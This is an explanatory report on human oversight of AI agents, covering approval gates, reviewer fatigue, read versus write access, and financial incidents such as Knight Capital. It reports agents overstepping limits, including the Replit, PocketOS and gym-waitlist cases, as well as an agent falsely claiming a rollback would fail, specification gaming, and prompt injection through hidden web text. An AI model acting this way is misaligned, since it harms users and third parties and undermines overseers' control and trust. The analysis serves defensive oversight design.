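With an approval gate, a wrong setting cannot do harm while it waits for consent, but the decision can wait only so long. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. Ghanem argues that if the result is below one, people cannot approve each action, so the organisation must either let the system act within limits set beforehand or not automate the action. The framework covers only software, and Ghanem leaves physical systems,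 where people often cannot reverse an action, to separate treatment. The comparison of times still applies to them. An operator who needs 60 seconds to review a request for more cooling water cannot approve it in time if it needs an answer in 40, and a missed deadline may do much more harm than it would in software.

The same rule applies to payments, over longer periods. If a bank allows recalls for 30 minutes and a clerk checks each notification within ten minutes during office hours, the firm supervises the payments its agent sends in those hours. A payment sent at two in the morning is unsupervised because no clerk would see it in time to recall it.

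### Information, competence, authority and workload

A person with enough time may still use it badly. Ghanem lists further conditions for effective review and concludes that an operator who cannot meet them should not count as oversight.

The reviewer needs the right information. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, since few people will read pages of raw logs. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in ordinary language, such as by saying that a command will copy a database without changing it. This helps only if the explanation is correct, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misdescribe it. IMDA warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not be a faithful account of its action. Hsu and colleagues propose showing the reviewer the specific resource that an action will affect. For a payment,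 this is the destination account, preferably taken from the bank's system rather than the agent's summary.

**Competence** means being able to judge the action, which often requires being able to do the task. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but cannot tell whether the code is robust. Ghanem would check competence by periodically having reviewers look for planted faults without help.

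Authority also affects how quickly someone can stop an action. If a night clerk spots a suspicious payment but needs a manager's signature to stop it, the manager's response time adds to the delay. Ghanem recommends drills that measure how long a halt takes in practice.

The reviewer's workload is easy to calculate but often neglected. A clerk who needs three minutes to check an invoice properly can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If the agent submits 400 a day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each, and the firm has in effect decided that most checks will be incomplete.

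### How skill and attention fade

Engineers ran into these problems decades before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, whose job Bainbridge describes as monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either calling someone more experienced or taking over.

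To take over, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding of it to find the fault. People keep both through practice, which automation takes away. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of the argument, adds that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what state the process was in. The operator in the cooling example has only 40 seconds to decide, because the alarm and the valve take the other 50. If the cooling agent works well for a year, the operator will be out of practice and will probably take longer to diagnose a fault, so an action that once passed the timing test may later fail it.

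Human attention limits monitoring. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary that shares its title with Bainbridge's paper, quotes her conclusion from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's objection to trying to save money by having less skilled staff watch a capable system. They would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that these problems remained unresolved after more than three decades of research and many accident investigations.

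Automation bias affects attentive people too, and the EU's AI Act names it in its rules on human oversight. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found the bias in both experts and novices. They also found that training and instruction did little to prevent it, though vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied. Ghanem also cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study is only indirect evidence about approval gates, because the programmers were writing code with help rather than approving an agent's actions.

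Ghanem uses a formula from software engineering to show why a second check can help less than its average success rate suggests. For a task *x*, let *b(x)* be the chance that the agent makes an error and *t(x)* the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two are independent for any given task, then across all tasks:

**P(error gets through) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)**

E means the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the tasks where the agent tends to make them.

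Suppose half of a firm's invoices are easy and half are hard. The agent gets 1 per cent of the easy ones wrong and 19 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 10 per cent. The clerk misses 10 per cent of errors on easy invoices and 90 per cent on hard ones, an average of 50 per cent. Undetected errors remain in 8.6 per cent of invoices, not the 5 per cent obtained by multiplying the averages, because most errors occur on the hard invoices, where the clerk is most likely to miss them. Ghanem hypothesizes, with some indirect support, that a clerk who reads the agent's conclusion first will do even worse because the clerk will adopt its assumptions.

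### What users of AI agents do

The most detailed figures on AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic has a stake in these figures because it has been promoting a mode that replaces most approval requests with an automatic check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, an ideal reviewer would approve 97. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code offered them, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

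An experiment in the later announcement gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

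People might be more careful at work than the testers were, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have guessed that the test environment was harmless. But real users see such requests for months rather than for one session, which could make them less careful. The decline within sessions could also be partly because the people who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 requests. Even so, the rate was very low early in the sessions, which fatigue alone cannot explain.

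Other users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

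Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that the monitoring prevents harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The figures don't show whether an interruption came just before a damaging action or just after it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

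Late corrections are often good enough in software, because programmers can test code and restore earlier versions. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context. Nearly half of them were for software engineering, so the estimate is weak evidence about agents that mainly send payments or move valves.

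### Too many gates or too few

Asking people to approve every action encourages them to approve without looking, but asking about very few leaves most actions unchecked. The usual proposal is to require approval only for the actions where it matters most.

Suppose the payments agent makes 400 payments a day and gets four wrong, one for £20,000 and three for £200 each. A clerk who has to approve all 400 catches 10 per cent of errors, so the firm loses £18,540 a day on average. If the clerk approves only the 40 largest and catches 60 per cent of the errors among them, the average loss falls to £8,600, even though nobody checks the 360 smaller payments.

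Nearly all of that saving depends on the assumption that a clerk with fewer requests becomes much more careful. If the clerk caught only 17 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, the loss would be £17,200. Cutting the number of gates is therefore not enough, and the firm also has to use the time it saves to improve the remaining reviews. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects, which would be impractical 400 times a day.

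Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions within strict limits will catch more errors than approving every action. Nobody has yet tested this directly, though the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment gives it some support. Because an audit happens after the action, it can replace approval only for actions that people can still undo, so Ghanem limits it mostly to reversible actions.

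Anthropic argues that policymakers should not require a person to approve every action, because that creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says they should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. This argument is good when applied to coding agents but weaker for payments that cannot be recalled, because nobody can intervene afterward. For those payments, the firm has to rely on approval beforehand or on a limit that software enforces.

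Automatic checks could replace some human approval. Anthropic's auto mode uses a second AI system to examine actions and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so having them approve every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

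Neither stopped the remaining 110 dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour but wants more independent evidence about the replacement. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

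Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice fits the company's experiment only if those reviewers are much more careful than the testers were. An action with only an automatic check is still unsupervised, because no person is in a position to stop it. The check works more like a limit in an operating envelope, though it is less predictable than a £500 cap.

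### Gates that an instruction cannot replace

An agent must be unable to bypass whichever gates an organisation keeps. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial of a coding platform in which an agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. A stored snapshot made the data recoverable. The vendor then made three changes that work whether or not the agent follows instructions: it separated live data from development data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

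People also bypass approval gates. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips requests. An employer that relies on approval therefore has to prevent employees from changing the setting, as administrators can with some versions of the product. CodeBuddy has a milder safeguard that can require fresh approval for a suspicious command even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

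Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. They leave open how to detect this. An approval gate that shows only the agent's own account of its action would make such persuasion easier.

### Checking whether approval is real

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A low rejection rate could mean that the agent makes few errors or that reviewers are missing them. Ghanem would compare the rejection rate with the agent's measured error rate. If 2 per cent of the payments agent's proposals are wrong and the clerk rejects 0.1 per cent of proposals, the clerk is missing at least 95 per cent of the errors.

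Response times are informative mainly when they are very short. A clerk who approves an invoice in half a second has not read it, but one who takes a minute may have been doing something else. Staff who know their employer measures speed can also wait before clicking.

Planting errors tests the reviewer directly. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a materially wrong proposal, intercepting it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person. Ghanem adds that planted errors keep reviewers in practice by giving them something to find when the agent rarely fails.

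The test needs enough planted errors for its results to be meaningful. If a clerk catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A clerk may catch every invoice with an absurd total and still miss one from a familiar supplier whose bank details have changed.

An organisation can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI. An accounts clerk, for example, would work out what the firm owes from the order and delivery record before seeing the proposed payment. This takes nearly as long as doing the job without an agent, so it suits a few large payments better than hundreds of small ones.

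If the clerk still catches only one planted error in seven, the firm should set the agent's spending limits as though nobody were checking.

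## Why is permission to write more dangerous than permission to read?

If nobody will catch an agent's mistakes, the damage they cause depends on what the agent can access and change. An agent that can only read a firm's customer records might misunderstand or leak them. With write access, it might also fill them with errors or delete them.

Security engineers sort this damage into three kinds. Data loses confidentiality when the wrong people see it, integrity when it becomes false, and availability when the people who need it cannot get it. Read access mainly threatens confidentiality. An agent usually has to read a system before it can change it, so write access usually threatens confidentiality as well as integrity and availability. This makes write access more dangerous than read access to the same system. But read access to one system can easily be more dangerous than write access to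 another. An agent that can read a hospital's patient files could do far more harm than one that can edit the canteen menu.

### Harm without write access

A leak is often harder to undo than a bad edit. A hospital can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot take back a diagnosis that a stranger has read. Agents are also an attractive target for anyone looking for secrets, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A single system may hold its users' requests, the organisation's documents and the keys to several other services.

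An agent needs a way to send data out before it can leak it, but a web browser can be enough, since opening a page sends some information to whoever runs it. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes how hidden text on a web page could lead an agent to reveal its user's personal data. Read access can also turn into write access, because an agent that can read a file containing a password has whatever access the password gives.

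Bad advice does harm through the people who follow it. They may notice the mistake, and they can act only at human speed, so there is some protection against harm that a direct command lacks. This protection is weaker when many people follow the same advice. An agent that wrongly tells 200 branch managers that a product is safe to sell could do more damage than one that can issue refunds of up to £20.

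### Changes that nobody can undo

An agent that opens the wrong file can open the right one next, but if it overwrites the wrong file, the old contents survive only if somebody kept a copy. Whether a write can be undone therefore depends heavily on the systems around the agent, and the agent may be wrong about those systems.

This happened in July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. The agent belonged to Replit, whose service builds software from requests in ordinary language. Its user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. The agent was working on software in development but could also write to the live production database. Lemkin had declared the freeze and, SFist (2025) reports, had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes first. Nothing in the software enforced either instruction. Geeks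 Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Rollbacks include database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, so anyone could have checked the agent's claim. A user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

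Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and offered a refund. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists reports of fabricated test results and fake data. Why the agent deleted the data is much less certain. Its later explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generated it when the user demanded an explanation.

If an agent can misjudge whether its own action is reversible, it should not choose which actions need a person's approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that system designers or operators make that choice.

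Other owners may have been less lucky than Lemkin. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. A so far unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

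### Speed and volume

Someone who deletes the wrong files by hand will probably notice after the first few, but an agent may finish before anyone looks. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code, and the figures in its title work out to about 466 files a second. At that rate, a user who intervened after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files.

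Ordinary software is just as fast as an agent, and faulty trading programs have lost fortunes in minutes. But programmers write that software's commands beforehand and can test them, whereas an agent composes its commands as it works, so a command may first be tested when it runs on the live system.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, which would still be 8,000 in every million. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a clerk misreads a tax rule, the error affects that clerk's invoices, whereas a thousand copies of an agent could make the same error in a thousand firms on the same afternoon.

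### Errors over many steps

Agents often need dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not affect the chance of success at another, then the probability that all *n* succeed is:

**P(all succeed) = rⁿ**

At 99 per cent reliability per step, 50 steps all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

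| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| **99.9%** | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| **99.99%** | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The formula is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 steps are searches that the agent can repeat until it finds what it needs, and the other ten are irreversible writes. If only those ten have to succeed the first time, the agent finishes without a lasting error about 90 per cent of the time. The number of irreversible writes can therefore matter much more than the length of the task. However, the agent will fail to notice some faulty searches, and these will lead to wrong writes later.

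Errors are also rarely independent, because the agent later reads and acts on what it wrote. If the payments agent files an invoice under the wrong supplier, it may then match the wrong order, update the wrong balance and send a reminder to the wrong company, even though each of these steps is correct given the first mistake.

A task with fifty steps, each 99 per cent reliable, has half an error on average. If the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of tasks contain at least one and 60 per cent contain none. If the errors come in groups of five, about 90 per cent of tasks contain none, but each of the remaining 10 per cent has five errors to find and repair.

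The problem can also spread between agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a system in which one agent produces false output under strain and the next accepts it as true. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. Abdelwahab works for Railway, which hosts software and data, and wrote this after an agent deleted a Railway customer's database.

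### More access than the task needs

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing changes. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took about nine seconds.

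Nobody had given the agent a key for this purpose. Abdelwahab writes that it found one stored on the user's machine. Railway offers keys that work for a single project, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. A second check was missing when a program sent the delete command directly. Railway deleted the volume at once, whereas customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds.

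Crane described 30 hours of disruption. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

Early and later reports differ on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Crane first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the company could not fully recover its recent data. Crane and Railway both later said that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching Railway's chief executive. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens, which would explain the confusion.

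Crane and Railway's chief executive still disagree about who is to blame. Crane stresses that Railway's system asked for no confirmation, while the chief executive stresses that the customer's agent had a key with full permissions. Each benefits if the other is blamed. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, which would have made this deletion easy to reverse, whoever was at fault. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent cannot go rogue if it uses Railway's newer connection, because that connection has a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

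Excess access also helps attackers. In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation uses an agent for purchasing. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The activity triggers no alerts because it looks in the logs like a trusted agent's normal work.

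Security engineers call this pattern a **confused deputy**. Somebody with little access gets a more privileged program to act for them. In the example, the organisation had rated the tool as low-risk, presumably because of what the tool itself does, but its risk depended on everything the agent could do. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, for only as long as it needs it, and rechecking its authority at every request.

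### Goals taken too literally

An agent can also cause harm while doing exactly what its instructions seem to require. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this **specification gaming**, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. If the agent could only recommend turning off the updates, an engineer would probably reject the recommendation immediately.

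A small real case became public in August 2026. An Australian man whom the press identifies only as Andrew asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's apps and accounts, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also cancelled the reservation of the first person on a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

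The agent seems to have had only an ordinary member's access. The booking software stopped members from making a reservation or joining a waiting list in someone else's name, but it did not check who was cancelling. When Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, it could not, because that meant joining the list in the stranger's name. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them. Although the deletion affected only one entry on a list, the agent could not reverse it, because it had permission to remove the person but not to restore them.

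The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the change. It relied on a report by Australia's ABC News, so it does not independently confirm what happened. Information Age reports considerable public scepticism, partly because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. It also quotes OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as saying that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do such things.

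Accounts also differ on whether Andrew prompted the cancellation. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argues that Andrew asked to move up the list when there was no legitimate way to do so. The Next Web replies that, according to the ABC, the agent had cancelled the reservation before he asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The order affects how much Andrew is to blame, but he seems to have asked only whether the agent could move him up, and it went ahead and did it. An agent without write access could have answered his question without cancelling the reservation.

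Any member of the gym could have used the flaw, but most would never have looked for it. Many services probably have similar gaps that have caused little trouble because few people have the skill or patience to find them. That protection weakens as agents improve. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already drawn attention to OpenAI models that accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, while working on a test.

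### Instructions from the wrong people

A language model receives both its instructions and the emails, documents and web pages it reads as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which text it should follow. An outsider who can put text in front of an agent may therefore be able to influence what it does, an attack called **prompt injection**. If the agent can only read and report, the attacker can distort the report or perhaps extract data, but if it can write, the attacker may be able to act with its permissions.

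This means an organisation has to trust many more people. The payments agent reads invoices, which come from the people with the most to gain from a wrong payment. Filters can catch some suspicious text, but ASD's ACSC and its partners expect input controls to reduce the risk only partly. A cap on payments still applies when a filter fails.

Manipulation can also come from inside the organisation. In another of the agencies' invented examples, an agent installs software updates on company devices and has broad write access to their files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The employee has no authority to delete logs, but the agent does, and nothing checks who it is acting for.

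Narrower permissions would have helped here even if the agent were no better at judging requests. An agent that installs patches does not need permission to delete firewall logs.

### Who is responsible

The update example is especially serious because the deleted logs might have shown investigators what else the employee had done. People or agents with write access can destroy the evidence that they misused it. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

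Even complete logs may not be enough to identify the cause of a mistake. Suppose one agent plans a payment, a second finds the account details and a third sends the money. If the money goes to the wrong account, each agent's records may look reasonable on their own. Running the task again may not reproduce the mistake, since an agent can act differently when given the same instructions. The agents may also keep making errors during the investigation.

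Legal liability is also hard to assign. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom The Next Web quotes on the gym case, says that only a legal person can be liable, and software is not one. He lists the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the faulty booking system as candidates. Criminal law may not apply to any of them. International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* describes three Australian computer offences that might cover such conduct, but all three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. No charges have been reported, and it is unclear who the stranger could complain to.

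Blurred responsibility damages a database only indirectly, by delaying the discovery of errors and weakening everyone's reasons for preventing them. An organisation can partly fix this for its own agents by naming a person responsible for each one, but that would not help a stranger when someone else's agent cancels their reservation.

### What mistakes cost in a year

An organisation can combine these dangers in a rough estimate:

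**expected yearly loss = number of writes × chance that each is wrong × share of errors not caught in time × loss from each uncaught error**

Suppose a firm uses one agent to edit customers' delivery addresses and another to delete databases it no longer needs. An uncaught error in an address sends a parcel astray, which costs the firm £20. Deleting a database that is still in use and can't be recovered in time costs it £1 million.

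| | Editing addresses | Deleting databases |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes a year** | 100,000 | 20 |
| **Chance that each is wrong** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Share not caught in time** | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Loss from each** | £20 | £1,000,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The two averages are equal, but only the first is much use for planning. The firm can expect about 100 stray parcels a year. If the errors are independent, they will usually cost between £1,600 and £2,400 in total, which the firm can budget for and compare with the cost of more checking.

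The second agent costs an average of £2,000 a year, but this combines about 499 years out of 500 with no loss and one year with a loss of £1 million. If the firm has £300,000 in reserve, that loss may close it, and it would then have no later years without losses to bring down the average.

The figures for rare events are also much less certain. The firm can measure its error rate well after 100,000 edits, but five years of deletions without an error give it only 100 successes. As a statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3 per cent. That is 30 times the rate in the table and would make the expected loss £60,000 a year. Published incidents cannot establish the true rate because firms don't report successful deletions.

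For such actions, the firm should decide the largest loss it could survive and grant only access that could not cause a larger one. A 48-hour delay on deletions might let staff catch 99 per cent of errors instead of 90, which would cut the expected loss to £200, but the worst case would still be £1 million. A backup that the agent cannot reach would reduce the worst case too.

### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

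ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners give advice that is stricter than this calculation. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process is worth keeping before building an agent to run it. Until standards and testing improve, they would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

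The advice fits poorly with the agencies' own observation that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. It may also seem too cautious, since known incidents are few compared with the millions of actions agents take, and people delete databases by mistake too. Crane told Leib that he was still extremely optimistic about AI and would keep using it every day. These are fair objections to a general ban on write access, but they are weaker for irreversible actions with very large losses, where a good record so far gives little reassurance.

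A bigger weakness is that a task's risk level is an unreliable guide to the harm an agent can do. Booking a gym class and fixing a login problem in a staging environment are both low-risk tasks, yet in both cases the harm came from what the agent was able to change while it worked. The agencies separately recommend minimal access, but an organisation that sorted its tasks by risk and left the permissions alone would have missed both problems. It is more useful to assess the worst thing an agent's permissions allow, even if its task never calls for it. An agent that handles money, for example, could have enough access to lose the entire account balance.

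## Why is unsupervised access to money and markets considered dangerous?

An agent with access to a firm's bank account can empty it quickly, and the firm may be unable to get the money back. Once a payment or trade reaches settlement finality, it is complete and nobody can cancel it merely because it was a mistake. Many bank transfers now reach that point within seconds. EU banks, for instance, must deliver an instant euro transfer within ten seconds, at any hour. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree, and a fraudster will probably have moved it already.

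Final payments are useful because a supplier who knows a payment can't be reversed can ship the goods at once. But a payment can become final before a clerk has finished reading the notification, which leaves no time to stop it.

Trading adds a further risk, because a program that buys shares by mistake leaves the firm owning them, and their price may fall before the firm can sell. The firm's holding also grows for as long as the error continues.

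Other people can also take advantage of mistakes in finance. If a program keeps buying at any price, sellers will charge it more. A supplier who discovers that nobody checks invoices below £500 can send more of them.

Finally, many firms may make the same mistake at once. If their systems all sell for the same reason, each sale lowers the price and may prompt the others to sell more. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that widespread use of a few AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike in a crisis.

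### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, malfunctioned. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes how the malfunction happened.

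1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones, and it counted the shares traded so that it knew when to stop.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the technician's work.
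4. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
5. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked properly. The eighth kept sending out small orders for each customer's order, however many shares it had already traded.
6. Staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

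In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute of the error, though the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close them.

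Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some traders got a much worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not halt trading. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. If they grew steadily, an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered within the first second. Knight instead relied on staff to watch a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

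No person could have intervened within a second, but staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening to find the fault.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's router was ordinary software with no AI model, and it did exactly what its code specified. The case shows what a mistake can cost when a program has write access to a market and nothing outside the program limits it, but it is not evidence that AI agents make more mistakes.

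Several of Knight's failings could easily recur with agents. A firm may leave a tool connected after retiring it, or send warnings to an inbox that nobody reads. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A firm could likewise fail to check an agent's payments against the invoices it received.

The router made about 1,500 trades a second, while a language model often needs a second or more to write one tool call. An agent that placed each order itself would therefore usually lose money more slowly than the router did, unless it wrote and started its own trading program or the firm ran thousands of copies of it.

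The router's fault was also easy to reproduce, because any test that sent one of the new orders to the eighth server would have revealed it. An agent, by contrast, can handle an invoice correctly in a test and wrongly the next day.

An agent might have handled the 97 emails better than Knight's staff did, since it could have read them all and perhaps worked out what they meant. But an agent that can read text is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which could not have affected Knight's router.

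### When each program works as designed

Programs can cause trouble together even if none of them is faulty. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. According to the official account by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

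That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if fast trading programs pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the selling program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers. Something like this seems to have happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff report as finding that high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

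The futures fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend more use of short trading pauses. The staff report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two are not independent. Both describe a failure that arose from how other programs responded to the selling program, so testing that program alone would probably have missed it.

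### But markets already let programs trade alone

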